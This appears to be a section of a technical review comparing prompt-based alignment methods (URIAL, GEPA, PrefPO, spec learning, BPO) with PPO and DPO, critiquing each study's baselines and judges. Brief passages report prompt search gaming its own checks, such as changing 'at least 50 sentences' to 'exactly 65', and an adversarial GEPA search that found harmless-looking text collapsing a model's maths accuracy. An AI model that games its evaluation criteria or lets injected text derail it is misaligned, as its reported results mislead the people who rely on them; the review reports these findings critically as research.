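Any baseline that scores below its own SFT model is suspect. PPO with a batch size of 64 scored below its SFT model on APPS, as did DPO on Instella-MoE, and changing the training setup fixed both. The PPO and DPO baselines should also use the same preference data as the new method, since changing the dataset can shift scores by several times PPO's average lead over DPO.

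| Condition | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answers | PPO or GRPO | PPO solved 22.4% of CodeContests problems and DPO none (Xu and colleagues) |
| Good preference pairs and time to tune | PPO | PPO scored 62.2 on UltraFeedback and DPO 61.0 (Ivison and colleagues) |
| Good preference pairs but little time to tune | DPO | Without a tuned reward model, PPO scored no higher than DPO in Tülu 3's development |
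| A weak reward model and a capable policy | DPO, online if possible | Online DPO won in this case with GPT-2-large (Shi and colleagues) |
| Answers in the data look unlike the model's own | SFT on similar answers first, then either method | A closer reference model raised DPO from 0.24% to 12.8% on APPS (Xu and colleagues) |
| A choice between better data and another algorithm | Better data | Better data added 6.3 points, and PPO added 0.7 on average (Ivison and colleagues) |
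| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards will follow | DPO after SFT | Reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than straight after SFT (*Olmo 3*) |

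## Aligning a model with one fixed prompt, written by hand or found by search

The simplest prompt-level methods put the same text in front of every request. People can write this text, or a program can search for it by testing many versions. On tasks with checkable answers, prompt search has outscored reinforcement learning. There is less evidence on preferences, and most of it comes from LLM judges.

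### URIAL: three examples for an untuned model

If alignment training changes only a little of what a model writes, a good prompt might replace it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured the change by comparing aligned models with their base models, which have only been pretrained. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the team gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token.

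The base and chat models ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", while the words that carried facts were mostly the same. The models differed more at the start of an answer than later. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment training mainly teaches the style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

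These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. A 250-token answer would contain about 20 tokens from outside the base model's top three, and a single one can determine the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that begins with "sorry" will probably become a refusal. The base model was also given the chat model's earlier words at every position, so the test doesn't show how well it would answer alone.

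Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, URIAL, to supply the missing style. It has a system prompt adapted from Llama-2-chat's and three questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open by engaging with the question, list points in detail and end with a short summary. The reply to the torture question expresses sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ones instead of simply refusing.

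GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety. The table gives the average of the six ratings.

| Base model | Base model with a plain template | Base model with URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
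| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered more than their relevance. Llama-2-7b scored 3.18 with ordinary examples that lacked URIAL's style. It scored 3.72 when the examples were the most similar questions from a collection of 800,000, still well below its score with URIAL's three fixed examples.

The claim that URIAL can match or beat aligned models rests on the last two rows. Mistral-7b-Instruct had only been through SFT, so the Llama-2-chat models are the only ones here with RLHF. URIAL leads the larger of them by 0.07 on a five-point scale. Responses also earn higher ratings for depth and engagement, which URIAL's examples were designed to demonstrate.

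### URIAL on a standard benchmark

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. These are some of their results:

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, aligned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
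| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL again beat the aligned versions of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, two of the models in the original study. It lost to the aligned version of every other model, usually by a point or more. A stronger base model did not help URIAL much. With URIAL, Llama-3-70B scored only 0.1 higher than Llama-2-70B on the first turn, while the aligned version of Llama-3-70B scored 1.6 higher than the aligned version of Llama-2-70B.

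Second-turn scores were worse in every case, probably because URIAL's examples are all single questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, still a point below the aligned model.

Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its prompt. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition, which differs from MT-Bench's defaults. With those settings and no examples, the base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored about 6.5 on the first turn, compared with 7.0 with URIAL. Random sampling hurt the base model a lot but made little difference to the aligned one. Alignment training therefore also makes a model's less probable tokens safe to sample, which a prompt does less reliably.

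Zhao and colleagues also removed the rules from the system prompt. This made no clear difference, so most of the prompt's effect came from the examples. The next table shows how changing the three examples affected first-turn scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
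| Answers from unrelated categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Examples with only answers worked almost as well as complete examples, which supports Lin and colleagues' view that the model mainly picks up style. But examples with mismatched answers worked worse than no examples, so the model also picks up the relation between question and answer, even when that relation is wrong.

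Adding more examples helped only if they were very good, and the scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Using a search to choose three examples to add to URIAL's worked better, raising the first-turn MT-Bench score to 7.43 on Mistral-7B v0.2 and 7.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 8.06 and 8.27 for the aligned versions. However, the search chose the examples by their effect on the MT-Bench score, so the remaining gap is probably larger on other questions.

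The official aligned models had far more training data than URIAL's three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT on the same examples, from 3 to 4,000 of them. With high-quality data, the two did almost equally well on the first turn, but SFT was clearly better on the second. A team with only a few good demonstrations loses little by putting them in the prompt rather than fine-tuning on them, as long as users ask single questions.

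### Automatic search with scores: OPRO

Writing a good prompt by hand takes trial and error, which a program can automate. OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2024), does this in a loop. A language model receives a list of earlier prompts, each with its score on a set of training questions, and writes a new prompt meant to score higher. The program tests the new prompt on those questions, adds it to the list with its score, and repeats. Cheng and colleagues compare BPO with OPRO.

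This loop's weakness is that each test returns little information. A score of 62% shows that a prompt failed on 38% of the questions, but not whether the model misread them, made arithmetic mistakes or put the answer in the wrong format. OPRO can also find odd phrases that raise the score for no obvious reason, which makes the prompt hard for people to improve.

### GEPA: reading the failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the model that writes the prompts much more to work with. Their method is meant for systems that call a language model several times, each time with its own prompt, for example to write a search query and then to answer from the documents found. It splits the training tasks into one set for finding mistakes and another for comparing prompts. The search then repeats these steps:

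1. Choose one of the existing versions of the system and one of its prompts to improve.
2. Run the system on a few tasks. Record its reasoning, any tool results and the scores, along with messages from the evaluation, such as compiler errors or the names of failed checks.
3. Ask a language model to read the record, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same tasks. Discard it if the average score has not improved.
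5. Otherwise, test it on every task in the comparison set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the comparison set.

HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from more than one document. The prompt for the second search began as a single sentence asking for a query, and the final version is about a page long. It instructs the model to search for information missing from the first document. Its example is a question about a region's population when the first document covers only one small parish in that region. Someone who had read a few dozen failed searches might have written similar advice.

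The choice in step 1 matters more than it may seem. A search that always improves the current best version tends to get stuck, because it keeps making small changes to one idea. GEPA instead keeps every version that is best on at least one task, unless another version is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. This is the *Pareto set*. Suppose there are three versions and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
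|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Version B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Version C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

GEPA drops C because A matches it on task 1 and beats it on task 2. It keeps B, the only version that solves task 3. The next round starts from A with probability 2/3 and from B with probability 1/3, in proportion to the number of tasks each leads. On four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always improving the best version.

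Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. They gave GRPO 24,000 *rollouts*, each a scored run of the system on one task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
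| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA leads GRPO by about 6 points on average, and most of that lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching documents. GRPO won on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 problems, so a six-point lead is about two problems.

The claim that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued because there was no way to know at that point that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Complete GEPA runs used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, which is still 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO.

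The GRPO baseline looks weak, since it made the model slightly worse on IFBench and barely helped on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues mention that other projects run GRPO for up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so their 24,000 may have been too few. They trained only a small set of added weights, but report a similar result when training the whole model.

These tasks also have checkable answers or fixed scoring rules, and none of them measures which answer people prefer. GEPA depends on evaluations that explain a failure, for example by reporting a compiler error or a missing document, and a preference pair contains no such explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GEPA would compare with PPO or DPO on human preferences.

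### PrefPO: comparisons by a language model

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) replaces the score with a comparison. A user supplies a starting prompt and a written description of a good answer. In each round, GPT-4o answers the training questions once with each of two prompts from a pool. GPT-5 reads both sets of answers without seeing the prompts, picks the better set and explains its choice. GPT-5 then uses the explanation to revise the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

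The idea comes from RLHF, but the preferences come from GPT-5 rather than people. The baselines are other prompt searches, not PPO or DPO. On nine sets of reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4o's average accuracy was as follows:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 71.3% |
| An existing prompt with three worked examples | 82.9% |
| PrefPO without labelled training answers | 83.9% |
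| TextGrad, which revises one prompt using written criticism | 85.0% |
| GEPA | 87.0% |
| MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and examples together | 87.3% |
| PrefPO | 87.5% |

The top three are too close to rank. The existing prompt already achieves about 70% of the best method's gain over the question alone, so a search deserves little credit unless it beats a decent set of worked examples. PrefPO barely does so without labelled training answers. On one of the nine sets, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the existing prompt scored 85.6% and beat every search.

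Prompt search can also exploit its own criteria, much as PPO exploits a reward model. Singhal and colleagues found this when they optimised a separate prompt for each of 148 difficult instruction-following requests. For example, a request for at least 50 sentences might become a request for exactly 65, which passes the check more reliably but changes the task. An LLM judge found such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the true rates are probably lower. But anyone can read the new prompt and spot the change, which is much harder with a change in weights.

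### Spec learning: a system prompt from 20 preference pairs

In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) use preference pairs of the kind DPO uses to write a system prompt, which they call a *spec*. A language model reads 20 pairs and proposes rules that would explain why the chosen answers were better. A program groups similar rules, removes duplicates, tests the rest on other pairs and ranks them by how often they apply and how accurate they are. Another model then turns the best rules into a spec of 150 to 300 words.

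The resulting spec can show what a dataset teaches. One dataset pairs working programs with copies that contain planted bugs. Its spec requires correctly spelled variable names and no typos in keywords or operators, which shows that the pairs are mostly about small slips and less about program design.

The team compared three versions of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct: the original, the original with the spec, and one trained with DPO on 1,000 pairs. The language model GLM-5.1 judged their answers to up to 100 new requests per dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first-named version won.

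| Dataset | Spec against original | DPO against original | Spec against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 66 | 71 | 83 |
| Code-Pref (programs with planted bugs) | 71 | 67 | 82 |
| Truthy-DPO (factual honesty) | 64 | 61 | 80 |
| Math-DPO (maths reasoning) | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| Code-Security (secure programs) | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| PsyCoPref (replies from a therapist) | 84 | 81 | 71 |
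| HH-Helpful (general requests) | 55 | 70 | 58 |
| Average | 70 | 71 | 75 |

The last column suggests that the spec is clearly better than DPO, but the other two suggest that they are about equal. On Stack Exchange, the spec beat DPO 83% of the time, yet it beat the original less often than DPO did. If the Bradley-Terry model held, with one score for each version, the win rates against the original would imply that the spec beats DPO only about 44% of the time.

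The judge, GLM-5.1, may be part of the problem. Its three verdicts on a request were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) 13% to 25% of the time, depending on the dataset, while coin flips would be circular 25% of the time. Its verdicts also matched the datasets' own labels on only 60% to 75% of the pairs used to check it, and it gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the PsyCoPref comparisons. The study used no human raters.

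The DPO baseline was not very strong either. Krishnan and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, although loss is a poor guide to win rate in DPO. The answers in the pairs came from public datasets, but a model that had already been through preference training gained much more from its own answers in Sun and colleagues' tests. The comparison did not include PPO.

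Even so, doing about as well as DPO with 20 pairs is useful to someone who has no more than that. More pairs didn't improve the spec. In an earlier test with another judge, specs from 10, 20 and 50 pairs beat DPO an average of 64%, 65% and 62% of the time.

The wording made a bigger difference. Specs written as a description of an expert beat DPO 70% of the time across five datasets, while numbered lists of the same kind of rules won only 47%. On the therapy data, the win rates were 60% and 11%. With differences this large, a team should test several wordings before concluding that a set of rules doesn't work.

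### How far a prompt can fall short in theory

The derivation of DPO also gives an exact formula for what a prompt leaves undone. It showed that the shared objective falls short of its maximum by β times the KL divergence from the policy to the optimal policy $\pi^*$. This holds for any policy, including the frozen reference model with a fixed text $s$ in front of the user's prompt $x$. The average shortfall is therefore

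$$\text{gap}(s) = \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, x)\,\big\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The gap is zero only if the text $s$ makes the frozen model answer every prompt exactly as the optimal policy would. The same $s$ has to work for all prompts. It can include separate rules for different kinds of request, but the frozen model must be able to select the right rule and follow it.

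A prompt can also shift the model too far. In the earlier example with two answers, the optimal policy for β = 1 raises the probability of the better answer from 20% to 36%. If a prompt raises it to 90%, the gap is 0.64, about ten times the gap of 0.06 with no prompt. Training lets a team control the size of the shift with β. Prompts have no such control, and rewording an instruction from "prefer short answers" to "always give short answers" may change the model's behaviour by an unpredictable amount.

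Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, derive a bound on how far prompt optimisation falls short of fine-tuning. Any such bound compares prompting with an ideal training run. Real training can stop well short of the optimum or go past it, so a prompt can beat a trained model, as GEPA's prompts did, without contradicting the theory.

The best prompt also depends on how the final answer is chosen. Some systems use *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2025) shows that a prompt chosen without considering this step can be the wrong one.

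Suppose prompt A always produces answers that score 0.6, while prompt B produces answers that score 1.0 a fifth of the time and 0.3 otherwise. With one answer per request, A is better because B averages 0.44. With the best of eight answers, A still scores 0.6, but B has an 83% chance of producing at least one answer that scores 1.0, and it averages 0.88. B is better than A with as few as three answers, but a search that scores only one answer per request would reject it.

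### What a fixed prompt can and cannot change

A fixed prompt works best when a few written rules cover most of what people want. This was not the case for HH-Helpful, the dataset of general requests. The spec beat the original model only 55% of the time, which is within the range of chance, while DPO won 70%. One version of the spec for this dataset, written as a list, told the model to recommend specific foods and avoid non-food items. A few of the 20 pairs were evidently about food, but the rule would have applied to every user. DPO can learn from many small regularities without stating them as rules.

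It is less clear whether the spec or DPO gives better answers to such requests. With GLM-5.1 as judge, the spec's answers beat DPO's 58% of the time, but with Gemma as judge, a spec made the same way won only 29% of the time.

Prompts do less for skills that the model lacks. Lin and colleagues found that open models with URIAL remained weak at coding and maths, and suggest that these tasks may still need training. GRPO's better result on competition maths is consistent with this, though GEPA did as well on LiveBench-Math. A prompt can help a model use a skill it has, for example with an instruction to check its steps, so poor results with one prompt don't prove that the skill is missing.

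Prompting also avoids the damage that training can do to a model's existing knowledge. Mistral-7b with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, but Mistral-7b-Instruct said it had not. Lin and colleagues picked out this one example, so it does not show how often training damages knowledge.

Unlike trained weights, a prompt can be reused on another model. Agrawal and colleagues used the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts that GEPA found on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A team that changes models often could keep most of the gain without a new search, at least on tasks like these. However, the model has to process the prompt with every request.

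The same sensitivity to wording makes fixed prompts fragile. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. Adding remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the same AIME-2025 problems from 76% to 10%. The model ended most answers by copying the final-answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

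Some people deliberately look for weaknesses in a prompt's safety rules. Krishnan and colleagues warn that users can override written rules more easily than trained behaviour, and that developers may trust the rules too much because they are easy to read. They did not test their specs against such attacks.

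## Rewriting each user's prompt: BPO tested against PPO and DPO

Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) rewrites each request separately, so it doesn't need one fixed prompt that suits every request. Cheng and colleagues tested it directly against PPO and DPO. BPO beat a briefly trained PPO model and roughly tied with DPO, so the results don't fully support their claim that it outperforms both.

### How the rewriter learns

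BPO's training data start as preference pairs from four public datasets. Filtering left 14,395 pairs: 2,940 from OASST1, 1,961 from HH-RLHF, 4,494 from Chatbot Arena and 5,000 from Alpaca-GPT4. People judged the answers in the first three datasets. GPT-4 judged those in Alpaca-GPT4, and the team kept only pairs in which it rated its own answer above one from an older model, text-davinci-003. About a third of the pairs therefore reflect GPT-4's preference for its own answers.

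DPO would train the main model on these pairs. BPO uses them to work out what the prompt lacked:

1. ChatGPT reads a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and compares the answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. ChatGPT then rewrites the prompt so that a model would be more likely to produce something like the chosen answer. Its instructions tell it to keep all the original information and not to copy detailed requirements from the chosen answer.
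3. A program discards rewrites in the wrong format.
4. Llama-2-7b-chat trains for three epochs on the pairs of original and rewritten prompts.

For the user with the dying basil, ChatGPT could add a request for likely causes to the prompt.

The last step is ordinary SFT. If $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ is ChatGPT's version, with $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x'_t \mid x,\, x'_{<t}).$$

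In use, the rewriter sees only $x$ and has no answers to compare, so it has to rely on what it learned about which additions usually help.

The main model plays no part in this training, so one rewriter can serve any model but cannot adapt to a particular model's weaknesses. The procedure adds rewritten prompts to the training data because ChatGPT produced them in the right format, without ever checking whether they lead to better answers.

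### What the rewrites change

BPO rewrites the prompt "Tell Me About Harry Potter" as a request for "a detailed overview of the Harry Potter franchise" covering its origins, main characters, magical world and themes. Cheng and colleagues read 500 rewrites and describe four common kinds of change, which often occur together.

| Kind of change | User's request | What BPO adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | Evaluate (6+2)*(2-2) | A step-by-step explanation |
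| Elaborating the request | Write a script that trims video files and restarts a computer | The script should be safe and accurate, and come with instructions |
| Giving a hint | Write a program that uses Zipf's law to find the five most common words | A statement of Zipf's law and the steps for counting words |
| Making the request safer | Design a drinking game | The game should be harmless and include safety guidelines |

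Some rewrites replace the user's request with a different one. A question about how to hot-wire a car becomes one about car security measures, and a request to predict which job will be most in demand in 2030 becomes a request about industries and job sectors. The team presents both as successful rewrites.

They also give three examples of errors:

- BPO turned "Open up a discussion about a given topic" into a request to discuss the future of artificial intelligence.
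- A request for a short essay on the Second World War became a request for a detailed one. The team blames training pairs in which the chosen answer had ignored the user's own constraints.
- A request to list five facts about dolphins from a given text lost the text.

Long inputs cause a related problem. When someone asks for a summary, the rewriter tends to change the passage as well as the instruction. The team also found that the rewriter had not learned to make useful changes to maths problems. They trained it only on single requests, not on conversations.

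### The results against PPO and DPO

The main experiment used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, two open chat models already trained with SFT. Cheng and colleagues trained a PPO version and a DPO version of each, and ran every version with and without BPO. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each judged the answers to 732 prompts from four test sets. The table gives win-rate differences in percentage points, averaged over the four sets.

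| Comparison | 7B, GPT-4 | 7B, Claude | 13B, GPT-4 | 13B, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against original | +7.0 | +3.8 | +8.7 | +7.6 |
| DPO against original | +20.4 | +10.8 | +18.1 | +9.4 |
| BPO against original | +18.5 | +14.4 | +13.1 | +12.8 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +6.0 | +7.9 | +9.0 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| BPO with PPO against original | +15.2 | +11.4 | +17.0 | +18.7 |
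| BPO with PPO against PPO alone | +14.8 | +6.7 | +12.3 | +7.8 |
| BPO with DPO against original | +29.1 | +22.2 | +32.9 | +20.4 |
| BPO with DPO against DPO alone | +12.8 | +10.6 | +11.2 | +14.0 |

With either GPT-4 or Claude as judge, BPO beat PPO on average and was nearly equal to DPO. Whether BPO or DPO improved the original model more depended on the judge. With GPT-4, DPO's gain was larger by 1.9 points on the smaller model and 5.0 on the larger one. With Claude, BPO's gain was larger by 3.6 and 3.4 points.

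The averages hide large differences between the test sets. These are GPT-4's verdicts:

| Test set | Prompts | BPO against PPO, 7B | BPO against PPO, 13B | BPO against DPO, 7B | BPO against DPO, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Eval (open-ended questions) | 80 | +28.8 | +8.8 | +11.3 | +10.1 |
| Self-Instruct Eval (practical tasks written by experts) | 252 | +11.1 | −4.8 | −11.5 | −3.6 |
| Dolly Eval (human-written requests) | 200 | +7.5 | +9.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
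| BPO-test (held-out prompts from BPO's own datasets) | 200 | +8.0 | +18.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

BPO's average lead over DPO depends on Vicuna Eval, the smallest set. On the 7B model, its 11.3-point lead on that set amounts to nine prompts. On Self-Instruct Eval, DPO won 130 comparisons and BPO won 101. The average counts every set equally, even though one has three times as many prompts as another. If every prompt counts equally, DPO leads by 2.5 points on the 7B model and 1.0 on the 13B model. Leads this small, in either direction, could easily be due to chance.

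BPO's lead over PPO is more robust, falling only to 11.2 and 6.8 points when each prompt is counted once. On the 13B model, though, the largest part of the lead comes from BPO-test, and BPO lost to PPO on Self-Instruct Eval. The BPO-test prompts resemble the rewriter's training prompts, but this should not favour BPO much because PPO trained on prompts from the same four datasets.

### Was it a fair test?

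The PPO baseline was probably weak. Cheng and colleagues trained the reward model and then ran PPO for one epoch each, with 16,000 examples for PPO, following the recommendations of the software they used, DeepSpeed-Chat. By comparison, InstructGPT's training sampled 256,000 answers. The appendix does not give the KL weight or the batch size, and PPO can fail if either is set badly.

The reward model picked the preferred answer in 80% of held-out pairs, compared with 63% to 72% in the projects described earlier. This may be partly because GPT-4's answers are easy to tell from text-davinci-003's. If so, the 80% is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be on harder pairs.

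The results also suggest that PPO could have performed better. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO improved on the original model by two to three times as much as PPO did. But in more careful comparisons by Xu's and Ivison's teams, PPO slightly outperformed DPO on chat tasks. BPO's lead over PPO may therefore be due more to how PPO was trained in this experiment than to the method itself.

DPO is the more informative baseline because it clearly improved both models. But the appendix gives no settings for it, so readers can't tell whether the team tried more than one β or learning rate. A better-tuned DPO run might have beaten BPO.

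BPO also relied on models that the baselines did not use. ChatGPT wrote the rewriter's training examples, and the rewriter started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which had already been through RLHF. Vicuna-7B with BPO runs two 7-billion-parameter models in sequence. The main model needs no training, but BPO depends on a good deal of alignment training already done on other models.

A useful control would have put one fixed instruction, such as a request for a detailed and well-organised answer, in front of every prompt. Many of BPO's rewrites add much the same request. Without this control, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from fitting the prompt to the user's question.

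Cheng and colleagues did not correct for answer length either. They instructed GPT-4 not to let length affect its verdict, but they also listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider. BPO's rewritten prompts often include requests for both.

The judge's preference can also depend on which version of the request it read. If BPO turned a request for a short essay into one for a detailed essay, a judge that saw the original should mark the long answer down, while one that saw the rewrite would prefer it. The judge's instructions have a space for the user's question, but the paper does not specify which version went there.

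*Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), a survey, repeats the claim that BPO outperforms RLHF and DPO but omits these qualifications. Its only source for the claim is Cheng and colleagues' own paper.

### Gains on top of PPO and DPO

BPO improved models that had already been through preference training. Adding it to the DPO models gave a win-rate difference of 10 to 14 points over DPO alone with either judge. The combination had the largest gain over the original model in every column of the results table.

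Cheng and colleagues call these gains orthogonal to those from training, meaning that the two kinds of method improve different things. The evidence is mixed. On the 13B model with GPT-4 as judge, DPO gained 18.1 points over the original and BPO gained 13.1, while the combination gained 32.9, slightly more than their sum of 31.2. On the 7B model, the separate gains add up to 38.9, but the combination gained only 29.1, which suggests some overlap. This is only a rough check, because win-rate differences don't have to add up even when two improvements are independent.

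Vicuna-7B gained 18.5 points with BPO alone, but only 15.2 with PPO and BPO together. With Claude as the judge, the gains were 14.4 and 11.4. A team already using BPO would apparently have gained nothing from this PPO run, although PPO did help on the 13B model. The 7B result may be another sign that the PPO training was poor.

BPO also helped models from other developers. With GPT-4 as judge, the gain was 22.0 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 20.5 for Google's text-bison, 12.9 for Claude Instant 1.2, 10.1 for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. The gain is the win rate minus the loss rate, so GPT-3.5-turbo won 54% of comparisons when given BPO's prompts and lost 32%. GPT-4's gain came mostly from Dolly Eval, where it was 28 points, compared with between 2 and 6.3 on the other three sets.

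The Llama-2-chat models gained between 16.8 and 18.1 points. The 13-billion-parameter version with BPO beat the 70-billion-parameter version without it by 11.9 points, but the 7-billion-parameter version with BPO lost to the same model by 7.1. The 70-billion-parameter version also improved with BPO, so the smaller model's win does not mean that a rewriter can replace a larger model.

### How much the preference data help

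To test whether the preference pairs mattered, the team asked GPT-3.5-turbo to improve users' prompts without training it on the pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo then answered the new prompts. With GPT-4 as judge, the new prompts gained 4.6 points over the originals, compared with 22.0 for BPO. With Claude as judge, they gained 6.5, compared with 19.3 for BPO. On Self-Instruct Eval, however, they lost to the originals by 18.7 points.

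Asking a capable model to improve a prompt is not enough. But unlike direct rewriting, BPO both uses preferences and trains on 14,000 examples of rewriting. To separate these two effects, one could train a second rewriter on prompts that ChatGPT had improved without seeing any answers. The team did not report such a test, so part of the gain may come from training on a consistent style of rewriting.

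The comparison with OPRO, a search method that learns from scores, tests whether each request needs its own prompt. For each of eight categories in the Dolly dataset, the team used 200 examples for the search and 50 for testing. OPRO ran for 200 steps and produced one prompt per category. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a reference answer.

BPO improved the scores in most categories, while OPRO lowered them in more than half and lowered the average. One of OPRO's summarisation prompts was "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?", which makes no sense for a summary of someone's life. OPRO had overfitted to a few of its training examples, and every text in the category got the same prompt. The failure is a good argument against careless prompt search, but a human-written instruction for summaries would also have avoided it.

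The team also ran BPO repeatedly on BPO's own output. On Vicuna Eval with GPT-3.5-turbo, the advantage over the original prompts grew through four rounds and fell slightly in the fifth. In one example, a user asked what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. The second rewrite adds the Holocaust, the third a request for a detailed analysis, and the fifth a confused condition under which the Holocaust "could have been prevented", none of which the user had mentioned. A judge may reward the longer, more wide-ranging answer even as the prompt moves away from the original question.

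### Better prompts as a way to make training data

BPO can also improve the examples used for SFT. Alpaca is a set of 52,000 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the instructions with BPO, had the same model answer them again, and used the new data to train the first-generation LLaMA models. They compared the results with models trained on the original Alpaca. These are the win-rate differences:

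| Model and new training data | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 1,000 examples | +22.4 | +19.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, 52,000 examples | +26.7 | +22.2 |
| LLaMA-13B, 1,000 examples | +36.5 | +32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B, 52,000 examples | +53.8 | +41.1 |

Training on 1,000 new examples gave better results than training on all 52,000 old ones. When trained on the full new dataset, LLaMA-13B won 75 of the 80 comparisons on Vicuna Eval and lost one. These gains, the largest in the paper, came from changing the model's weights.

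The same model wrote both sets of answers, so the improvement must come from the prompts. Longer answers may explain part of it, since prompts that ask for more detail should teach the new model to write more. The baseline was also easy to beat because it was trained only on Alpaca's original answers.

### BPO on newer models

The most useful later test of BPO is in *PAS* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a competing method. It tested BPO with six models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for answer length. The table shows how many points each score changed when BPO rewrote the prompts.

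| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (April 2024) | 0.0 | +8.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 preview (November 2023) | −0.2 | +5.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | +0.7 | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (November 2023) | −3.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | −3.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +4.1 | +5.7 | +4.8 |
| Average | −0.4 | +4.0 | +2.1 |

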